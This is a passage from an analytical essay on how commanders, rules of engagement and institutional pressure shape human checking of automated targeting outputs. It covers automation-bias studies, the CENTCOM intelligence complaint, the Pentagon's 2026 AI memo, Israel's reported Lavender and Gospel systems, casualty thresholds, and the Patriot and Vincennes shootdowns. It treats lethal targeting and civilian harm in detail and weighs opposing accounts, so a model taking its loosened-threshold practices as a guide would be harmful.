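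The later test closest to military work is Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In it, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the students the experimenters held accountable.

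The result is weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect, possibly because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying and an experimenter's instruction adds little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report the same pattern across students and commercial pilots. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. Targeting analysts are professionals too, so the students' results are an uncertain guide to them.

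Wilkins also questions the earlier studies because the researcher was in the room as an authority figure. People may have checked more because someone in charge was watching. In Wilkins's own study, 40 people played a simulation with an automated partner and no supervision. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that no one was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, so the expectation alone seems to have mattered. But Wilkins did not measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

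The finding from 2000 is about accountability for accuracy and overall performance, and gives no reason to expect the same benefit when a commander judges a unit on speed or on the number of targets. A review of the wider research, cited by Wilkins, found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Analysts who know that the commander wants more strikes do not meet the second condition. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, also cites earlier work in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated what someone else would prefer.

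So the effect probably depends on which question the analyst expects to face. An analyst who expects to be asked "Why did you approve this?" has a reason to look for evidence, while one who expects "Why did this take two hours?" has a reason to approve quickly. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments had a commander who wanted a high count.

### The complaint at US Central Command

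The best-documented case of analysts who believed that their leaders wanted a particular answer concerned written assessments of the war against the Islamic State. People drafted these assessments and other people edited them, with no algorithm involved.

On 28 May 2015 a member of CENTCOM's intelligence directorate wrote to the inspector general of the Defense Intelligence Agency, accusing three senior intelligence officials of imposing a "false narrative" that Iraqi forces were doing well with American help and the Islamic State was struggling. The officials allegedly did this through many daily changes, small and large, and later through a new layer of managers. A second complainant made similar accusations, and other witnesses said that bad news needed more proof than good news.

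The Defense Department's inspector general opened a full investigation in September 2015, and a team of more than 30 people interviewed 120 witnesses. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) rejected or failed to substantiate the main accusations:

- Investigators found no assessment that contained false facts or analysis.
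- They did not find that leaders intended to distort intelligence, or that the editing distorted it systematically.
- They lacked sufficient evidence that leaders suppressed intelligence or delayed it for improper purposes.
- They did not conclude that anyone had committed misconduct.

The investigators also compared the first and final versions of a random sample of 140 intelligence products and recorded whether each edit made the Islamic State look stronger or weaker. They found no statistically significant difference between the two over the whole period, from May 2014 to September 2015. From October 2014 to January 2015, however, more edits in the sample made the group look weaker than made it look stronger.

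Yet almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion when investigators interviewed them at the command's intelligence centre believed that their leaders were skewing the work, according to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (Fine, 2017), the acting inspector general's testimony to a House subcommittee. The investigators believed that this led some analysts to "self-censor" by not trying to submit assessments that they thought would conflict with what their leaders wanted.

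The dispute over vocabulary shows how such a belief can take hold. Some witnesses said leaders had banned words that described poor performance by Iraqi forces. Others said the leaders wanted standard military terms and less emotional language. Investigators found no written list of banned words, and some of the supposedly banned words appeared in finished products. Fine attributes much of the mistrust to leaders who edited heavily without explaining much, at a time when the work was already fast and unrelenting. The leaders also preferred intelligence they had high confidence in, and sometimes left out reports that troops on the ground had not confirmed, when they could have included them with a caveat.

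A House of Representatives task force had been harsher in an interim report published before the inspector general's. The Joint Task Force concluded that management changes from mid-2014 had led CENTCOM to issue intelligence at odds with the judgements of many of its senior analysts. HSToday quotes the task force as finding the products typically more optimistic than events warranted. Among the inspector general's witnesses from other agencies, some found the products consistent with their own and others found them somewhat rosier, but none called them inaccurate or unreasonable. The two inquiries conflict over how far the products strayed, but less than it first appears, because much of the inspector general's task was to judge intent, and an office can produce overly optimistic work without anyone intending to deceive. General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM when the findings came out, praised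 the analysts' work and said the report confirmed what he had seen there.

For targeting, the most useful finding is the self-censorship. Analysts can fall silent because of what they believe a superior wants, even if the superior never gave such an order and would deny wanting it. An auditor who searches a command's records for objections that a commander overruled will miss the ones analysts never wrote down, so a low number of objections can mean either that the target files were good or that analysts had stopped objecting.

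The CENTCOM case can't show how often analysts hold back under pressure from commanders. The unclassified findings are only that "some" did, and those analysts were assessing a campaign, and no strike depended on their approval. A machine output that supports the commander's preferred answer might add to the pressure by making that answer seem more authoritative, but the case doesn't test this.

### What the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy rewards

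Analysts at CENTCOM had to guess at much of what their leaders wanted, but the Pentagon's leadership has put its wishes on AI in writing. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the memo from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, so the phrase could refer to AI models that do not behave as intended or to parts of the department that have not yet agreed with one another.

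Several of its orders turn speed into something that officials must measure:

- The Pentagon's digital and AI office has to set measures of deployment speed and operational cycle time for seven priority projects, and report on them every month. One of the seven, Agent Network, covers AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- The same office has to measure how much people use AI systems and what effect the systems have on missions. Decisions about future funding are to rest mainly on these measures.
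- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The "blockers" that the memo wants to eliminate include obstacles in data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

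Most of the memo concerns how quickly the department buys and installs software. It does not order analysts to approve targets faster or tell them to trust what they see. Hegseth seems to have had in mind officials who hold up data or permits. There is also a serious argument for the policy, because troops go without a useful tool if their force takes years to field it, and the memo asks for feedback from operators within days. The office could also choose to include how often a system is wrong in its measures of mission effect.

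But the memo does not require anyone to count the errors users catch or the nominations they reject. If a unit's budget depends partly on how much it uses a system, its leaders have a reason to dislike an analyst who keeps rejecting the system's output. Shorter testing would also leave more faults for that analyst to find.

There is no proof yet that such language changes what analysts do. The memo shows what leaders asked for, but evidence of an effect would have to come from the units, for example from comparing how often analysts rejected nominations before and after January 2026 in units that report cycle times and in units that do not. The campaign against Iran began only seven weeks after the memo, and the officials who described the Minab inquiry blamed the haste on the demand for an overwhelming assault. An effect is still plausible, because analysts in the CENTCOM case read a great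 deal into what their leaders seemed to prefer.

### When the alternatives never reach the commander

Pressure from commanders can deter an objection only if someone has noticed a reason to object. Talbert argues in *The Triage Trap* that a fast workflow can keep people from noticing one, because the software selects which options reach the commander.

A commander whose aircraft are overhead with a few minutes of fuel left might see three buildings on the screen and pick the wrong one because the software ranked it first. This is automation bias. In the triage trap, the software has already discarded two of the buildings and shows only one, so the commander can approve or refuse it but has nothing to compare it with. Training commanders to be more sceptical helps against automation bias but does little about the triage trap. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to state when a system must display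 rival explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

The evidence in the essay is thin, as Talbert partly acknowledges. It cites contested reporting on Israel's Lavender system, whose operators reportedly spent little time on each proposed target. It also cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but Talbert concedes that the crews could see the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. The closest example comes from a training exercise Talbert took part in. Software monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to recognise a man who left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise. It ranked that camera below others with higher-confidence matches, so his exit dropped out of view. An analyst found him only because another sensor suggested that he had left and the recording still existed. The analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk.

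Commanders have never seen everything, because staff officers summarise the plan for them and routinely drop options from it. CENTCOM's leaders did something similar without any software when they left out unconfirmed reports, since readers could not question what was not on the page. Software can filter more before any person looks. A commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, but can get that answer about software only if the system keeps what it discarded and somebody has time to search it.

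Arguably, a machine can also make it easier for a junior analyst to object. Suppose a colonel wants to strike a compound and a lieutenant has doubts. The software has scored the compound at 0.4, and every target the unit approved in the past month scored above 0.7. The lieutenant can ask why this target should be an exception, instead of setting personal judgement against the colonel's. A consistent score does not depend on who is present, and if the colonel goes ahead anyway, there is a record of that decision. Records helped in a limited way at CENTCOM, where investigators could test the complaint against the edits only because the drafts had survived.

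This works only when the machine's output contradicts the superior. If the output also supports the strike, the lieutenant has to argue against both. A record can also be consistently wrong, like the database entry for the Minab school. People sometimes disregard correct machine output, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

The lieutenant also needs to see a compound's low score in order to cite it against a superior. A system provides this evidence if it keeps low-ranked compounds on the screen with the reasons for their ranking, but not if it shows only the top-ranked ones.

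## How do rules of engagement set the amount of checking?

A lieutenant might object to a colonel's planned strike on a compound because the software gave it a score of only 0.4. If the rules of engagement forbid strikes on anything below 0.7, the lieutenant has a much stronger case, and the colonel needs an exception from someone more senior. If the rules allow strikes from 0.3 upwards, the same score supports the colonel, and the lieutenant needs another reason to stop the strike.

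Armed forces rarely publish their rules of engagement, so outsiders learn about them mostly from leaks, interviews and official denials. The fullest public account of how such rules governed the checking of machine outputs concerns Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli programs used in Gaza, and Israel disputes much of it.

### Six settings that raise or lower scrutiny

Suppose software flags a man as a member of an armed group because of his phone contacts. The table gives strict and loose versions of six rules that could apply to him, using invented numbers.

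| Setting | Strict | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | A score of 90 out of 100, and an analyst has read the intelligence behind it | A score of 60 |
| Sources | Two that do not depend on the same telephone | The score alone |
| Approval | A senior officer, after a lawyer's review | The officer on shift |
| Casualty threshold | Any expected civilian death sends the file to a higher headquarters | Up to 20 expected deaths stay with the local commander |
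| Class of target | Commanders approve each person by name and role | Commanders approve every member of the group in advance |
| Doubt | Hold until someone resolves it | Proceed unless someone disproves the nomination |

The number of sources matters only if they are independent. If the score is wrong for one man in ten, and a separate informant would wrongly confirm one in ten of those errors, requiring both leaves one man in 100 wrongly nominated. But if the second source is another program that reads the same telephone, both will be wrong when the man has lent it to his brother, and the error rate will stay close to one in ten.

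The rule for doubtful cases, whether to hold or proceed, matters most when staff cannot settle a question in time. If analysts remain unsure about 200 files out of 1,000, all 200 go to the strike crews under a proceed rule and none do under a hold rule. A hold rule also requires the person who wants the strike to find more evidence, while a proceed rule leaves that work to the person with the doubt.

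*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that with a reliable system, a high identification threshold reduces deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. It adds that analysts and commanders need to know how a model reached its figure and that other kinds of intelligence should corroborate it.

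Strict rules also make it easier for analysts to object. An analyst who sends back a file because it has one source instead of two is following orders, and doesn't have to claim better judgement than their commander. According to a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, Israeli analysts previously had to confirm each entry in the military's target bank with at least two independent sources and keep the entry up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

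Another of the earlier Israeli rules allowed the air force to hit certain high-rise buildings only when they were empty, intelligence sources told the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* describes how staff telephoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched drone footage to check that people were leaving, which took two or three hours. Under that rule, doubt about whether a family was still inside was a reason to hold the strike. But the rule did not encourage anyone to question whether the tower was worth destroying. One source said the floor with a link to Hamas was an excuse for bringing down the building.

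### How Lavender and the Gospel reportedly worked

The same article, from November 2023, described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A source who worked in the military's targeting division said staff followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and believed superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

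Lavender recommends people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described roughly this sequence for suspected junior militants:

1. Data scientists gave the software information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned what they had in common.
2. It rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features that could raise such a rating, including frequent changes of telephone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
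3. The military chose a score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, one officer said, the system marked 37,000 people.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man.
5. Tracking software reported when he was at home. If the expected civilian deaths were within the limit, the air force could bomb the house.

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of them. The army then authorised sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to find out why Lavender had selected someone or examine the raw intelligence, and according to one account they treated its output as though it were an order.

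The check in step 4 rested on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably an error. An officer the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and checked dozens a day. He explained that it doesn't take long to tell whether a voice is male. He said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

B. also described pressure from above, with superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." On days without enough targets, he said, the military lowered the score required for an attack. A wider definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Command pressure seems to have worked here by changing the threshold. Lowering it turned people who had scored too low into valid nominations all at once, so no superior had to overrule an analyst on any particular file.

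Another source told +972 that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make. If only senior officers had been allowed to make such additions, he would have had to explain his reasons to one of them.

### What a 10 per cent error rate implies

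If the sample's 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender would have marked 3,700 of them wrongly. This figure is rough for several reasons.

A sample of several hundred leaves some uncertainty. With 300 people in the sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or from about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The larger problem is that the list kept changing. People whom the system adds when commanders lower the bar have weaker evidence against them, so they are more likely to be errors. Say that the list had 20,000 names when staff took the sample, and that 2,000 of them were wrong. If a lower bar then added 17,000 names, 30 per cent of them wrong, the list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent. (The 20,000 and the 30 per cent are invented. If the sample came from the longest list, this problem disappears.)

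The staff who checked the sample reportedly judged whether an identification was correct by affiliation with Hamas, a broader category than membership of its armed wing. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

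The 3,700 figure is also not an estimate of deaths, because it leaves out relatives and neighbours, and because many of the people Lavender marked may never have been targeted in a strike.

B. defended the policy by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another defender argued that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, and accepted that civilians would die by mistake. Judging whether the machine was an improvement requires knowing how often people doing the same job were wrong, which neither investigation reports. The *Post* reports that an internal audit found one Israeli language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, but that tool was not Lavender.

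### How an analyst can follow the rule and leave the error in place

An analyst who has to confirm only that the target is male might listen to a recording and hear a man talking about his shift at a civil defence station. This is evidence that Lavender has mistaken a rescue worker for a fighter. But it has no bearing on whether he is male, so she can approve the file and still comply fully with the rule. If she is working through dozens of files, she may not even take in what he is saying.

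She might think Lavender is a poor system and still approve everyone with a male voice. Automation bias would make the problem worse, but the error can occur without it. Training her to recognise a false match would help only if finding one gave her grounds to stop. The rule weakens the first of the four conditions for a successful challenge by directing her attention to the voice, and the fourth by making anything else she finds irrelevant to the decision.

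The check could catch some mistakes, such as when a man had handed his phone to his wife. It would miss cases where a man gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, which B. said was a common error. If women held the phones in one-fifth of 3,700 wrong entries (a share invented for illustration), a perfect check would remove 740 people from the list and leave 2,960 wrongly listed.

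Listening for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would not have helped much either. Someone would have had to confirm who was holding the telephone to catch the error about the brother, and look at why the rescue worker had scored so highly to catch the error about him.

### Israel's account and the Washington Post's

The Israeli military rejects this description. It told +972 that its programs are auxiliary tools, that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate, and that staff individually assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say such tools are used at a very preliminary stage of targeting. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence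 officers then review the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says they sometimes send one back.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. In his reading, the Israeli statements correctly describe the tools' purpose and the intended process, while the anonymous officers describe what happened under pressure. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second check in the reply he examined. To support his view, he cites the air force's total of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time. If each target went to one lawyer, that would leave about 17 minutes per target.

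The numbers do not establish Elliott's conclusion that staff obviously skipped important steps. The figure of ten lawyers is an estimate based on another estimate, and he accepts that staff had probably validated some of the targets before the war. The 100 hours also came before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied beneath the article that lawyers do not have to review every file, although doing so is best practice when there is time, and that anonymous sources call for much more caution. He also said that he had reviewed thousands of files, and that his concerns had several times averted a strike that would undoubtedly have killed civilians.

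The *Post* investigation, the fullest independent check on +972's reporting, draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, and its account of the review differs in part. In the first days of the war, a target centre with about 300 soldiers worked around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people familiar with the work said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war.

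Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite the *Post* for this in a footnote.

The *Post*'s text supports the second half of this better than the first. The cut from two sources to one is a change in the rules, as the footnote suggests. But the *Post* also reports that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. It doesn't say how many seconds that check took. It does quote a person who thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in wartime but objected that staff "sometimes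 cut all the work".

The two halves of the footnote are also compatible. The rules can permit a check that takes seconds, and B. described his own 20 seconds as the protocol. Practice most likely varied, with some analysts spending hours on a file and others, for some targets and at some times, only confirming a man's voice. According to RUSI's commentary, Israeli targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. The share of strikes that followed each kind of check is unknown.

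The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. The reported authorisation to adopt the lists came about two weeks into the war. But an officer whom +972 calls E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, and another source said that the list grew some weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. These sources may have served in different units or may misremember, but the differences make it hard to estimate how many strikes the male-only check covered.

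The staffing figure helps us estimate whether a shortage of time forced the shorter check. If all 300 soldiers spent 12 hours a day only on these checks, they could give each of the 37,000 people a 30-minute check in just over five days. At five hours each, the longest time the *Post* reports, the checks would take about 51 days, and at 20 seconds each, less than an hour and a half. These estimates are too short, because only some of the soldiers vetted Lavender's output and they had other targets to check. Still, they suggest that the military could have chosen a check longer than 20 seconds but shorter than five hours.

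Evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers the scale of AI use more than how its outputs are checked. The Associated Press found in company records that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the 7 October attack (Fortune, 2025). This increase doesn't show how carefully the outputs were checked, if at all. Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* discusses a *Wall Street Journal* report from May 2026 on an Israeli task force that uses facial recognition, intercepts and location data to find everyone who took part in the attack, including a man who drove a tractor through the border fence.

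The task force's list is an example of a whole class of target. Before the war, the Israeli military had reserved the term "human target" for a few dozen senior operatives whom it was allowed to kill at home. After 7 October, according to +972's sources, it extended the designation to every member of Hamas's armed wing. An officer no longer had to show that a man was important enough to justify bombing his house, only that he belonged to the armed wing, and the military had software that could make that classification for tens of thousands of people.

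### Casualty thresholds in practice

The military also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each target. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, immediately after the attack, the military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The newspaper also found that the military had removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, and that the high command had approved a few strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk, Country News reported. Israel acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules but said its methods remained lawful, according to The Forward. The figures, however, come from unofficial sources.

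| Force and period | Target | Reported limit on civilian deaths | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, 2014 | Senior militant | 1 | Mimran, a former Israeli military legal adviser, in the *Post* |
| Israel, before October 2023 | Junior militant | 0 | +972's sources |
| Israel, first weeks of the war | Junior militant | 15 or 20 | +972's sources |
| Israel, during the war | Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on several occasions | +972's sources |
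| United States, war on the Islamic State | Low-level commander | Typically 0 | General Peter Gersten, in +972 |
| United States | Osama bin Laden | 30 | Gersten, in +972 |

The US figures are cut-offs. Gersten, who was deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the war against the Islamic State, said a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from normal procedure and needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

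A threshold for civilian deaths limits those deaths directly, but it also determines how many people look at a file. If a junior suspect's house holds 12 civilians, a threshold of zero sends the file to a higher headquarters, where somebody may ask how the staff know that he is a militant. With a threshold of 20, a mid-ranking officer can approve it locally, so a higher threshold can also remove a check on whether the suspect was correctly identified.

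Sources on the Gospel described how such a number became sufficient by itself to permit a strike. One said that when the directive was "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. A security official involved in earlier operations told +972 that in his time, a target with the same label was approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived in the house.

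A daily limit also encourages questions, because it makes strikes compete for the same allowance. If a command may endanger only 50 civilians a day, a doubtful target with ten civilians in the house uses up a fifth of the allowance, which gives staff who want to strike something else a reason to challenge it. This is an inference from how limits work, and the reports on Israel's change do not describe its effect on staff.

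All these rules depend on somebody estimating who is in the building. One soldier told the *Post* that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula. Analysts counted the telephones connected to a nearby mast and divided that count by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the file could go to a commander.

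In a hypothetical district of 4,000 people, 900 connected telephones would give a result of 22.5 per cent, and so a green light. But if each telephone belonged to an adult who had stayed with one child, 1,800 people, or 45 per cent, would still be there. A district average is also a poor guide to any one building, since a family of 12 may have stayed in a street that everyone else has left. An analyst who knew about the family would have had to object to a green result. The soldier thought that ringing the residents would have been more accurate, but much slower.

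B's account is the clearest sign that the limits changed what officers did. He said the limit for a junior militant was 15 in the first week and then fell to five, which made attacking really difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The limit later rose again. Lowering this one setting stopped strikes while the analysts and the software stayed the same. However, this is only one anonymous officer's account, and another officer remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service.

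Data on deaths are consistent with a permissive policy but do not prove its effect. The monitoring group Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The *Times* used this figure, and Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* repeats it. Some of the dead may have been fighters, and a strike can kill more people than its planners expected.

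### Do looser rules protect troops?

Stricter rules can let dangerous people escape. In 2002 an Israeli bomb killed Salah Shehadeh, who led Hamas's armed wing, along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After the outcry, the military used a smaller bomb the next year on a house where the group's leaders were meeting, but it was too weak and they escaped. The Forward describes a similar case, in which a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander survived an attempt on his life in 2014 after receiving a warning meant for civilians. In 2023 Israel struck without a warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

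The argument for looser rules is that delay also causes casualties. A rocket crew can fire again while a headquarters reviews the target, and troops who must wait for permission lose the initiative to an enemy who does not. On procedure, Cox says that forces defending troops under attack do not need a formal estimate of civilian harm, and he argues that separating intelligence staff from operations staff would mean missed targets and more risk to civilians. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the *Post* that the faster Israel removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. RUSI's commentary links Israel's preference for air strikes over ground operations partly to domestic pressure to protect its conscripts.

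These arguments are strongest when a target is about to attack someone. They are much weaker for junior suspects, whom the military reportedly bombed at night in houses where, sources said, no military activity was taking place. Elliott points out that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so the main threat was rockets, and finds it hard to believe that all of the first 3,600 targets were active launch sites. B. himself said that the police and civil defence workers included under the wider definition did not really endanger soldiers. He thought the policy had made Israelis safer in the short term but less safe in the long term, because Hamas would find recruits among bereaved families.

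A force can write rules that require less checking when its troops are in immediate danger. The rules could let a platoon under fire act on one source and its own judgement, but still require two sources and a senior officer's approval to attack a man asleep at home.

The Trump administration has backed looser rules of engagement since 2025. In February of that year, CBS News reported that the administration had relaxed limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields, giving commanders more authority to approve them and widening the range of people they could target. Speaking to generals and admirals at Quantico on 30 September 2025, Hegseth dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" and promised to loosen restrictions on those who fight.

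The reported February change affects two of the six settings, approval and class of target. It does not show what level of certainty or how many sources US forces require. A speech does not set rules of engagement, but officers may take it as a sign of which mistakes their leaders will forgive.

Whether a check is compulsory can also matter a great deal. If the rules had required the civilian-harm review that was reportedly missing before the Minab strike, somebody would have had to request a waiver to skip it, and a more senior officer would have had to grant or refuse the request.

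## Does pressure always push people towards the machine?

Air-defence crews are allowed to fire on less evidence than usual if they believe someone is about to attack them. Official inquiries examined two cases in which crews used this authority and killed people who posed no threat: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS *Vincennes*'s shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988. In both cases, the crews used older automation that sorts radar tracks by fixed rules. The Patriot crews trusted a wrong output, but the *Vincennes* crew missed correct data, so pressure does not always make people side with the machine.

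### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming directly at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired. The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that part of the immediate cause was that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement (Caplin, 2004).

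The board found several contributory factors:

- **Criteria.** The Patriot's computer held very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
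- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery lacked its normal link, not that it fired by itself.
- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

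The crew had about one minute to decide. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second aircraft was American, and its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was the third person to die in the two shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that the system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, and described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. A largely automatic protocol can still leave people a choice. The British summary describes shooting down the Tornado as the crew's decision, though it does not name the battery's mode.

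The protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose they made three million such observations and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in every million (both figures are invented). It would raise three false alarms and nine real ones, so a quarter of its alarms would be wrong. A crew who knew that the system almost never misclassifies an aircraft could still badly misjudge how far to trust an alarm.

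The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or deaths. If crews had been in the habit of waiting before they fired, one might have got through. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in the friendly-fire incidents.

### Seven minutes on the USS *Vincennes*

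On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team, reconstructs what happened next using witness accounts and data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

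| Time (GMT) | Flight 655 | On the *Vincennes* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Takes off 27 minutes late | Radar detects it 47 nautical miles away |
| 06:49–06:50 | Comes within 40 miles | Radio warnings get no answer. Crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter. A gun jams, and the ship turns hard to bring another to bear |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. Headquarters agrees, but wants it warned first |
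| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | A last warning gets no answer. A petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

All 290 people on board died. Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

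The report of an F-14 had some support from an instrument, because one console briefly picked up a military identification code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had left the console's range setting on the airport, and unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never reappeared, but the aircraft was still labelled an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

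The tapes contradicted the report of a descent. They showed altitude rising steadily until the missiles hit, and the petty officer's own console would have shown the same. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, although the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. The petty officer broke into the command circuit whenever he could, and towards the end he was reportedly shouting. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had worked with and found reliable.

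Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on that adviser. The large tactical screens could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a smaller display. Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat and left an inexperienced one in that officer's old post. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought this had removed a double check.

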